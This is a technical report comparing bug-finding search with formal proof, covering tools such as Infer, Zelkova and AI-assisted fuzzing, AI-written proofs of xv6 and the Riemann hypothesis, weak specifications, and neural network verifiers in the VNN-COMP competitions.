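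Facebook's programmers also persuaded the Infer team to give up on a proof. In 2016 the team was developing a tool to prove that programs have no data races, which occur when two threads can use the same memory at the same time and at least one is writing to it. The team expected to need another year, but engineers working on the Android News Feed were about to convert it from one thread to several and needed help sooner. So the team built a faster tool, RacerD, to find races instead of proving their absence.

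Programmers fixed more than 2,500 races that RacerD reported in the year to March 2018. About half of its reports led to a fix, a lower rate than for Infer's earlier checks, but programmers valued the reports because races are hard to debug. One of the Android engineers said the conversion would not have been possible without Infer.

The engineers needed enough confidence to make a risky change, and a bug finder gave it to them. They also had some evidence about what it missed. Over the same year, people observed only three Android data races that RacerD had missed, all caused by mistakes in its implementation. Facebook tries to count missed bugs by checking crash logs, security reviews and reports from outside researchers. These checks reveal some of the bugs the tool misses, but not those that nobody notices.

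### A logic for proving that a bug exists

RacerD's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealized version of the tool reports only real races. For programmers who stop reading after a few false alarms, this is arguably more useful than a guarantee that it reports every race.

Peter O'Hearn, who worked on Infer, presented a general theory of such guarantees in 2020 and called it incorrectness logic. It reverses the logic that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for proving programs correct. Both describe a piece of code with a triple, made up of a condition on the starting state, the code, and a condition on the final state:

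- **Hoare's triple**, {P} code {Q}: every final state that the code can reach from P satisfies Q.
- **O'Hearn's triple**, [P] code [Q]: the code can reach every state in Q from some starting state in P.

Consider the two lines from the start of this report:

```
y = x + 3;
if (y == 13) abort();
```

A valid incorrectness triple for this code is:

[x is any integer] code [abort, with x = 10 and y = 13]

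The only state in the result is x = 10, y = 13, and the program reaches it from x = 10, so the triple proves that the abort can happen. If the result were "abort, with y = 13", the triple would be invalid, because the result would include states the program cannot reach, such as x = 5, y = 13.

Hoare's triples stay valid if Q is made larger, while O'Hearn's stay valid if Q is made smaller. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, quote O'Hearn's summary of the practical difference, which is that a correctness proof may omit details along a path but must cover every path, whereas an incorrectness proof must keep the details but may skip some paths. A tool can therefore examine only two of a program's million paths and still report a bug that is certainly real.

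The logic also allows a tool to follow a loop a few times and stop, as bounded model checking does. Sometimes it can also prove what later passes can reach without following each one. For example, if a loop starts with x at 0, adds 1 on each pass, and may stop after any number of passes, a short proof shows that x can reach 242.

Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025) note in *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* that many bug finders lack the theoretical basis that verifiers have, and that a logic like O'Hearn's can provide one. The guarantee that a reported bug can occur still depends on the assumed starting condition. A function may crash on a call that the rest of the program never makes, as may be the case with the crashes DART found in oSIP.

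### When the buyer pays for assurance

Some buyers do pay for evidence that failures are absent. Aviation is the clearest case, because an aircraft maker must convince a regulator before it can sell anything. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, lists what the maker has to show. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets formal analysis replace tests or reviews for some of these goals. The analysis must be sound, so a tool like Coverity's, which may miss bugs, does not qualify. The maker must still do some testing on the real hardware.

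Certification records the absence of failures in a document that costs money to obtain. Changing the compiler for a safety-critical system often means paying to certify the system again, so some of Coverity's customers kept using compilers that were decades old. Coverity had to buy copies of these compilers on eBay to make its tool work with them.

Amazon sells assurance to a much larger market. Its cloud customers write access policies, which are lists of rules about who may read or change their data. The rules can interact in confusing ways. Suppose a policy has these three:

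1. Allow requests from network A or network B.
2. Allow requests from organization 2.
3. Deny requests from network B unless they come from organization 1.

You can't tell who has access by checking each rule in a policy separately. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates the whole policy into a formula and gives it to several SMT solvers. To check whether the policy is stricter than some limit, a solver can look for a request that the policy allows and the limit forbids. In an example on the AWS Security Blog, the author found that a storage folder was open to the public and added a rule to close it. Zelkova then proved that the new policy was strict enough.

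*Neha Rungta's 2022 CAV keynote* (Amazon Science) describes the selling point as a "universal statement" about security, which covers more than anyone has tested or fuzzed. But most customers will not write a specification, so Amazon built IAM Access Analyzer, a service that lists who has access from outside the customer's account so that the customer can say whether each case is intended. For the three rules above, the list would be network A, organization 2, and network B together with organization 1. The second entry is slightly too broad, because rule 3 blocks organization 2 on network B. Amazon accepts this because an exact list would be harder to read.

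The customer can count, assign and close each entry, as with a bug report, while the solver's proof shows that no one else has access. Customers can also use Zelkova to block a policy before it takes effect if it fails a standard they have set, according to Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning*.

A failed proof can cause problems that users notice. If the solvers run out of time, Amazon treats the folder as public and may lock out its legitimate users, even though they changed nothing. Amazon's engineers mention that with smart locks, this could keep people out of their homes. A newer solver, cvc5, was better on many queries but slower on others, so the engineers added it and kept its predecessor. Coverity's customers also disliked upgrades that changed their results.

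Amazon uses proofs internally too. All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026) describes a company-wide analysis of where data flows, which checks rules such as "credentials are never logged". Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* reports that Amazon proved a new authorization engine correct before using it to handle a billion requests per second. Even with the proof, Amazon tested the engine by comparing its decisions with quadrillions of real ones.

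### A billion queries a day

SAGE's developers described their work as the largest use of an SMT solver to date, with 3.4 billion constraints since June 2010. In 2022 Amazon reported that its policy checks were generating a billion SMT queries a day, a rate that would pass SAGE's total in less than four days.

Easy queries do not seem to explain the difference. In the Office run described earlier, SAGE's solver averaged about 0.04 seconds per query. Amazon's policy queries take about 0.2 seconds to tens of seconds, though the computers and solvers differ.

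Later figures are at least as high, but they cover more kinds of work:

| Source | Queries per day | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2022 | 1 billion | SMT queries about access policies |
| Whalen, 2023 | More than 1 billion | SAT and SMT solvers, including checks of networks, code and hardware |
| Amazon Science, 2026 | About 1 billion | The solver cvc5 alone, across several products |
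| Amazon Science, 2026 | "Billions" | All services from Amazon's automated reasoning group |

The second figure comes from Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, and the third from Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*. The last is from the company's account of the group's first decade, which does not give the number of queries that go to SMT solvers.

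If "largest" means the most queries, these figures contradict the claim that finding bugs in programs is the largest use of SMT solvers, at least among uses with published totals. They do not show that proofs are worth more, since one SAGE query that exposes a security hole in Windows may be worth more than millions of routine policy checks.

Amazon's solver queries can end in a proof or reveal a bug, such as a policy that lets a stranger read a customer's files, and the published totals do not separate the two. But Amazon acts on both results. When a customer has turned on Amazon's protection against public access, a storage folder stays open to its intended users only if the solvers prove that the policy does not make the folder public.

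## Has AI changed the cost of proofs and of bug finding?

Proof used to take far more work than search, mainly because people had to write it. The Hyper-V proof took more than ten people several years, while a fuzzer needs little more than computers and some starting files. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to handwritten proofs than to any gap in the theory. Large language models can now write many of these proofs. They have also become very good at finding bugs, so easier proofs do not necessarily end search's advantage.

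### What language models added to fuzzing

DARPA followed the Cyber Grand Challenge with the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, in which the organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. To get credit for finding one, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 and patched 43. It also lists 18 real vulnerabilities that the organizers had not planted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition's records, reports 25 such vulnerabilities.

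The AIxCC teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is about $152 per successful task, but a task could be a patch or a verdict on someone else's bug report, so $152 is not the cost of finding a bug. Dividing the total by the 72 vulnerabilities DARPA counted gives about $5,000 each. This figure is higher partly because several teams often found the same vulnerability.

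To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, with 16 processor cores per target and up to six hours per run:

| | Planted | Found by the fuzzer alone | Found only by the teams | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C programs | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java programs | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

Triggering some of the 22 vulnerabilities that only the teams found required a valid PDF or spreadsheet file, or compressed data. Random changes rarely produce such inputs, but a language model can read the code that processes them and write a script to generate one. For 15 of the 22, the systems also knew which recent change to the code to inspect. A longer fuzzing run might have found a few more, but one team that used only ordinary fuzzing and language models still found several that the fuzzer had missed.

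The systems relied heavily on older tools. All seven ran fuzzers in parallel, and six used language models to write starting inputs for them. To detect bugs, they mainly used sanitizers, checks that a compiler adds to stop a program when it misuses memory or breaks some other rule. Only one team found a planted integer overflow, because detecting it required a sanitizer other than the usual one. Solvers played a much smaller part. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of techniques, only the winning system, Atlantis, used mixed concrete and symbolic execution. The two C vulnerabilities that nobody found involved encryption or bit shifting. Language models kept making mistakes with these operations, and the researchers think a model would need a tool to check its work.

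After the final, DARPA offered more prize money for finding bugs in important open-source software. The teams had found another 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### More bug reports than people can check

Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, had found its first real vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. It later found a flaw in the database software SQLite that, according to Google Cloud, was known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Techzine reports that years of fuzzing and manual inspection had missed the flaw.

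By 2026, AI models were finding possible vulnerabilities by the thousand. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives earlier figures for one of those models, Mythos Preview:

| | May 22, 2026 (Mythos Preview) | November 2, 2026 (all Claude models) |
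|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures imply a false alarm rate of about 6 percent, far below the 30 percent at which Coverity's customers began to ignore its tool. But the firms did not review a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that outsiders cannot judge such a model without knowing the false alarm rate of its unfiltered output, because similar models also report plausible bugs in patched code. The later figures only partly address this objection, because outside firms had reviewed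 only about one-sixth of the candidates.

Some companies have checked the results on their own code. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and considers the false alarm rate better than human testers'. Anthropic also says Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, although these test much more than bug finding.

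The shortage of reviewers weakens one of search's main advantages, which is that wrong guesses waste little effort. When SAGE made a wrong prediction, it wasted a single test run. A plausible but wrong report from a language model can waste hours of an expert's time, unless it includes an input that makes the program fail. Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that an AI tool at Mandiant, Google's security company, produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. Its work on public software had led to 12 official vulnerability records, with another dozen on the way. In one investigation, however, it found more than 100 verified serious flaws in two days.

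### How much AI can prove about software

Failed proofs take much less human time when a language model writes them, because a proof checker rejects them automatically and the model can use the error message to try again.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested this on thousands of small tasks. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The researchers used three languages. Dafny and Verus (a tool for the language Rust) send most of the proof work to an SMT solver, so the model has to supply only hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the model must write more of the proof itself. Models usually had five attempts per task:

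| | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The solutions were typically under 100 lines. Models did better at verifying existing Dafny programs. The best result on one set of such tasks rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent for a single model about a year later.

Newer systems do much better in Lean. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) reports that the leading agent, Aleph, proved 94 percent of a set of goals taken from projects such as verified compilers. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes another system that nearly solves the current benchmarks.

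Whole projects are harder, because changing one function can break proofs elsewhere. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 real code repositories, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best agent completed 27 of the repositories, and ten were not completed by any agent. On the hardest repositories, agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building reusable general lemmas. The tool described in *KVerus* (2026) verified 23 previously unverified functions in a real Rust system and succeeded on 51 percent of tasks in repository-level tests.

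The most impressive AI-written proof about real software so far concerns xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify the kernel's 6,657 lines of code in 102 days, including the time to build a new framework for reasoning about the hardware. The proof is written in Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, and has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for every line of the kernel. The two researchers did not have to read the proof, because Rocq checked it. But they planned it in detail, helped design the intermediate specifications, and wrote the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper.

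Their main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of the listed errors, whatever order the processor cores take their steps in. The theorem applies to the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It does not guarantee that the system prints anything, so the researchers ran the kernel in an emulator to confirm that it does. The theorem also does not rule out one program learning another's secrets, and it holds only if their model of the hardware is accurate. While working on the proof, they found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the existing model of the processor.

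Cost may still limit this kind of work. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* describes the price of model calls as prohibitive and notes that the proof of seL4, another kernel with about 10,000 lines of C, involves around 70,000 goals.

### Why the Riemann hypothesis was easier to specify

AI can now produce mathematical proofs that are millions of lines long. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the Lean version has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, ten times the length of the xv6 proof. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, so much of the original length was unnecessary.

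Lean's users certified the proof within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They also ran it through several independent checkers, because the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July had shown that Lean's kernel could accept a bad proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. Nobody had to understand the argument to do any of this, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide to it still leaves the central inequality unproved.

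The checkers could show only that Alpöge had proved some theorem. To be sure that it was the Riemann hypothesis, people needed a formal statement they could trust. Before the proof existed, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described one written for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had examined that statement carefully, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the task easier by changing the statement.

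A new program does not come with such a statement. Someone must decide what it should do for every input, how fast it must run, what it may reveal and what to assume about its surroundings, and those decisions can change with the next release. Even for sorting, which most programmers would consider easy to specify, Groce and colleagues' first specification allowed a routine to lose numbers.

### What AI-written specifications leave out

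Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, re-created an existing system in which a language model writes Dafny programs, and ran it 1,640 times on a set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. For those programs, Dafny had proved basic facts, such as that the program always finishes, but not that it gives the right answer.

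Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined requirement. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition can be useful without such a reference, so this figure makes the specifications look somewhat worse than they are. The example in the model's instructions had no postcondition, which probably explains why the model rarely wrote one. The experiment gives more reason to object to reporting only how many programs a verifier accepts than to doubt AI's ability to write specifications.

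The researchers' own system requires every specification to include this kind of reference, but 11 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15 percent on another. A wrong or incomplete specification is the most likely cause, though the tests cannot rule out other causes.

Correct answers may not be enough either. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems, but only 6 of those passed the competition's tests. Dafny doesn't check speed or memory use, and 44 of the solutions were too slow and 2 used too much memory.

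Benchmarks can contain weak specifications too. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 percent had overly weak specifications, and another 15 percent had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language. So the model had solved a different task from the intended one in roughly a quarter of these solutions.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests specifications automatically. The paper calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to prove that any two permitted outputs for the same input are equal. To show that one is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program until it finds a version that still passes verification but gives a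 different output.

One program in their study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too big. Its specification, which the benchmark had labeled strong, required only that the answer not be negative, so a version that always returned 0 also passed. The original program returned 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks and found that 85 percent were weak. In one benchmark, 70 percent of the single-function specifications labeled strong were actually weak. A weak specification can still be correct, since a program that finds a shortest route may have several equally good answers. But the ladder example shows that a successful proof can establish very little about a program.

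### Does cheap proof end search's advantage?

Bursuc and colleagues expect AI to greatly reduce the work that proofs require. They imagine compilers verifying programs automatically while people write only specifications. Two researchers verified the complete xv6 kernel in less than four months, which supports this expectation. The growing backlog of bug reports is further support, because people must still read many of the reports, whereas a machine can check a million-line proof. Proof also becomes more valuable as AI makes bugs easier to find, since attackers can use the same models to look for any that remain.

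The opposing view is that AI has made searching for bugs less work too, but has not solved the problem of deciding what to prove. The AI Cyber Challenge systems found vulnerabilities that fuzzing had missed, using no specification beyond the sanitizers. A proof of xv6 required a model of the processor, memory and disk, and a theorem that people had to judge for themselves.

The second view seems closer to the evidence for most software, but a missing specification also causes trouble for people who rely on search. An input that crashes a program proves that something is wrong, but does not show what the repaired program should do. Zhang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code an input that triggered each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. For 53 of them, it wrote a patch that passed every automated check, but human reviewers found no correct patch in 20 of those cases. One patch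 stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors.

AI can also help check specifications. Vero let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the benchmark's own code was wrong, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. DafnyCert settled 91 percent of its cases automatically. These tools can find contradictions and gaps, but someone still has to decide whether a gap matters.

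Easier proof should therefore matter most where people already agree on the specification, such as proving that a program never misuses memory, that a new version behaves like the old one, or that decompression undoes compression, as AI agents proved for lean-zip. The main obstacle there was the labor of writing proofs, which AI has greatly reduced. Intel dropped tests for the Core i7 because of its own proofs, but the benchmarks and the xv6 proof do not yet show a company doing so because of AI-written ones.

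## Are neural network verifiers good at finding counterexamples?

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called parameters, are set by training instead of by a programmer. Nobody can review it line by line, so researchers have built verifiers that prove properties of networks or return counterexamples. These verifiers do find counterexamples, but on most networks a much simpler search, which cannot produce proofs, finds nearly all the same ones.

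### What the verifier has to show

Neural network verifiers usually check whether every input in a given region produces an allowed output. For an image classifier, the region might contain every version of one photo in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255 of its range, and an output is allowed if it gives the photo its original label. This property is called local robustness, and a proof of it covers only that photo and those small changes to it.

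As with programs, the verifier searches the region for an input whose output is not allowed. The network's units make this difficult. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0.

A ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Once the side is fixed for every unit, the whole network is a linear function, and a standard method called linear programming can find its largest value exactly. But 50 units allow up to 2^50 combinations of sides, which is more than a quadrillion.

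A complete neural network verifier tries to avoid most of these combinations:

1. It calculates lower and upper bounds on the sum entering each unit. If the sum cannot be negative, the unit leaves it unchanged. If the sum cannot be positive, the unit outputs 0. Either way, the verifier knows which side the unit is on.
2. It uses these results to bound the network's output. If the bounds contain only allowed values, the verifier has proved the property.
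3. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into one case for each side of zero, and repeats the process in both.

When a case has no undecided units, it is linear, so the verifier can solve it exactly. Given enough time, the verifier therefore either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

A network with two units is enough to show this:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from −1 to 2

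Suppose the property is that f is at most 1. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges gives −1 to 2 for f, which neither proves the property nor reveals a violation. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the units as independent. For f to equal 2, the first unit would have to output 2 and the second 0, but when x = 2, the second outputs 1.

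Both units are undecided, so the verifier splits:

| Case | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x | 1 |
| x from 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth combination is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. The table proves that f is at most 1. If the property were "f is at most 0.9", the second case would violate it, and the verifier could return x = 1 as a counterexample.

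### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Early attempts at verification encoded each ReLU for an ordinary SMT solver as a choice between two formulas. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues avoided much of this splitting in *Reluplex* (2017), an SMT solver that handles ReLUs directly. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent, then repairs them, and splits a unit only when repairs are not enough.

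For example, to find a violation of "f is at most 0.9", Reluplex might start with x = 0 and set the two units' outputs to 1 and 0. Their difference of 1 exceeds 0.9, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 1. Changing x to 1 makes both outputs correct, so the solver finds a counterexample without splitting any ReLUs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many ReLUs never need a split, which makes the method practical.

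Mixed-integer programming instead adds a variable d to each undecided unit, which must be 0 or 1. If the unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy four conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × d, y ≤ z − l × (1 − d)

With d = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z. With d = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. An optimizer designed for such problems can then search for the worst output.

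α,β-CROWN is now the leading verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes it as combining bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits the problem and bounds the parts again. It places straight lines above and below each undecided ReLU, which gives tighter bounds than simple ranges.

In the example, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (2/3)(x + 1) between −1 and 2. ReLU(x − 1) never falls below the line a(x − 1), for any slope a from 0 to 1. Therefore:

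f(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − a(x − 1)

The right-hand side is linear, so its largest value is at one end of the range. It equals 2a at x = −1 and 2 − a at x = 2. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of 2, no better than before, but a slope of 2/3 gives 4/3. The α part of the tool adjusts such slopes automatically.

A bound of 4/3 still does not prove that f is at most 1, so the tool splits the first unit at x = 0. When x ≤ 0, f is 0. When x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and a slope of 1 gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, which completes the proof after one split instead of two. In a larger network, a split is a condition on a unit deep inside the network, and the β part builds these conditions into the bounds. Graphics processors can compute the bounds for many cases at once.

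Bounds like these can still be very loose. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of "severe overapproximations" but says the approach works well in practice.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

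Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. They check four on all 45 networks and six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

These queries are now a standard part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN and two other tools settled all 186. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

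Each counterexample is a specific encounter in which a network's scores break a rule. It does not show that the aircraft would collide, because that also depends on later advisories and how the aircraft move. Checking for collisions requires a test of the whole system.

### How much does a gradient attack find?

A gradient attack searches for a counterexample without trying to prove anything. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an input in the region and calculates how a small change to each input value would affect the output. It then steps toward a violation, returning to the region if the step leaves it. After a fixed number of steps, it can restart from another random input.

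Suppose we use PGD to search for a value of f above 0.9. From x = 0.3 the function slopes upward, so the attack climbs until it succeeds. From x = −0.5 the function is flat, so the attack has no direction to follow. A third of random starts fail this way, but a run of ten starts would fail completely only about once in 59,000 runs. The attack can never prove that f stays at or below 1, however many starts it uses.

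*SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that verifiers often run an adversarial attack before the slower complete search. A verifier's total therefore doesn't show how many counterexamples needed the complete search.

Earlier comparisons ran the two methods separately. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that an exact verifier found a counterexample for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for some on which PGD failed. PGD was most likely to fail when only changes close to the permitted limit would work. In an example from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts could not make a network misread a handwritten eight, but an exact solver found a permitted change that made the network read it as a two.

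These misses are usually narrow. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) used a pool of strong attacks to look for the smallest change that makes a network mislabel an image. On average, the changes the attacks found were about 4 percent larger than the exact minimum for handwritten digits and about 2 percent larger for small color photos.

VNN-COMP 2026 offers a larger, though indirect, comparison. One entrant, SuperSimple, ran PGD and then tried to prove the property with bounds, but never split a case. All its counterexamples therefore came from the attack. On the benchmarks where it solved anything, the totals were:

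| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 |
| Logic puzzles encoded as networks | 34 | 50 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 |
| Power-grid models | 0 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 273 | 277 |
| Total | 1,007 | 1,087 |

The simple attack found about 93 percent as many counterexamples as the winner, on a machine without a graphics processor. Most of the difference comes from two artificial benchmarks. One consists of logic puzzles, which are SAT formulas rewritten as networks. The other, SoundnessBench, contains networks that researchers trained so that attacks would miss their counterexamples. Without these two benchmarks, the simple attack found 98 percent as many counterexamples as the winner.

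A complete search is needed even less often than the remaining gap suggests. SobolBox, which samples inputs and improves the most promising ones, found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations and 49 of the 50 in the logic puzzles.

SuperSimple solved nothing on the remaining eight benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN found 95 counterexamples. SobolBox found all 29 violations on two of these benchmarks, so those two did not require a complete search either. The traffic-sign benchmark, which accounts for 36 of the 95 counterexamples, may be a real exception. Its networks round internal values to +1 or −1, so their outputs are flat almost everywhere and the gradient gives an attack little guidance.

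The choice of problems affects these figures. For a benchmark of small vision transformers, the proposers removed nearly all images for which PGD had found counterexamples with up to 1,000 restarts. No verifier found a counterexample among the 200 images that remained. This suggests that PGD had missed few, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 unsettled, and some of those could have counterexamples.

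Hybrid fuzzers such as Driller divide the work in a similar way. Attacks on neural networks probably leave less for the solver to find, because they can follow the gradient, while a fuzzer trying to guess a 32-bit number has no similar guide.

SAGE made no further use of its many unsatisfiable queries, but in a network verifier these give users the proofs they want. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. The benchmark designers largely determined that ratio, but an attack could not have produced any of the proofs.

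Missing a few counterexamples can lead someone to choose a bad network. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes a method that uses a verifier to compare networks trained for the same task and discards those that disagree too much with the others. When the researchers replaced the verifier with gradient attacks, the attacks sometimes underestimated the disagreement, and the method kept bad networks that it had removed when using the verifier.

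### Retraining on counterexamples

Developers usually cannot repair a network by editing one faulty line, but they can add counterexamples to its training and hope that it also learns to handle similar inputs. This is called adversarial training. The counterexamples usually come from gradient attacks, because training needs many of them quickly. The sentence classifiers and vision transformers in VNN-COMP were trained this way.

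Verifiers have a larger role in cersyve, a set of tools for training safety certificates, which are networks that mark which states of a controlled system are safe. A verifier checks that every marked state obeys the safety rules and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. The second condition is the same idea as an inductive invariant for a circuit.

The cersyve tools include verifier-guided training, and their benchmark contains an initial and a fine-tuned network for each task. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 networks correct and found counterexamples for the other six. Fine-tuning would produce this even split if it had repaired every faulty network, but the totals alone do not establish that it did.

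Retraining can change parameters throughout a network, so an earlier proof may no longer apply and the verifier has to run again. Some researchers therefore use bounds during training to produce networks that are easier to verify. One such network classified 83.5 percent of small photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent would keep their correct label after any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent.

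Even these networks were slow to check. Across six of them, 2,994 of 60,000 queries reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, which adds up to about 35 days of running time.

### Solved shares and wrong answers

The competition's main track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

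| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries in the main track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Settled by α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Wrong answers from α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answers from all tools | 62 or 495 | 1,135 |

The high solved shares owe a lot to the sentence classifiers. They supplied 1,080 queries each year, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them.

Counterexamples are usually easy to confirm, but some in the 2025 competition broke the property on one computer and not on another. Different hardware can round numbers differently, which matters when an output is extremely close to the limit. The organizers therefore counted wrong answers in two ways, getting 62 when they required an exact violation and 495 when they allowed an error of one millionth.

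SobolBox gave 437 of the 495 wrong answers. It can report a property as proved when its samples show no violation, and its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. Verifiers designed to be sound also made mistakes. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 SoundnessBench queries, but CORA reported 18 of them as proved and NeuralSAT 12. The contradictory answers all earned points under the exact check. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed SoundnessBench, so it may have suited their tool.

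In 2026, Agate gave 955 of the 1,135 wrong answers. Its developer says a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples, so most of these errors were probably not false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 queries and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

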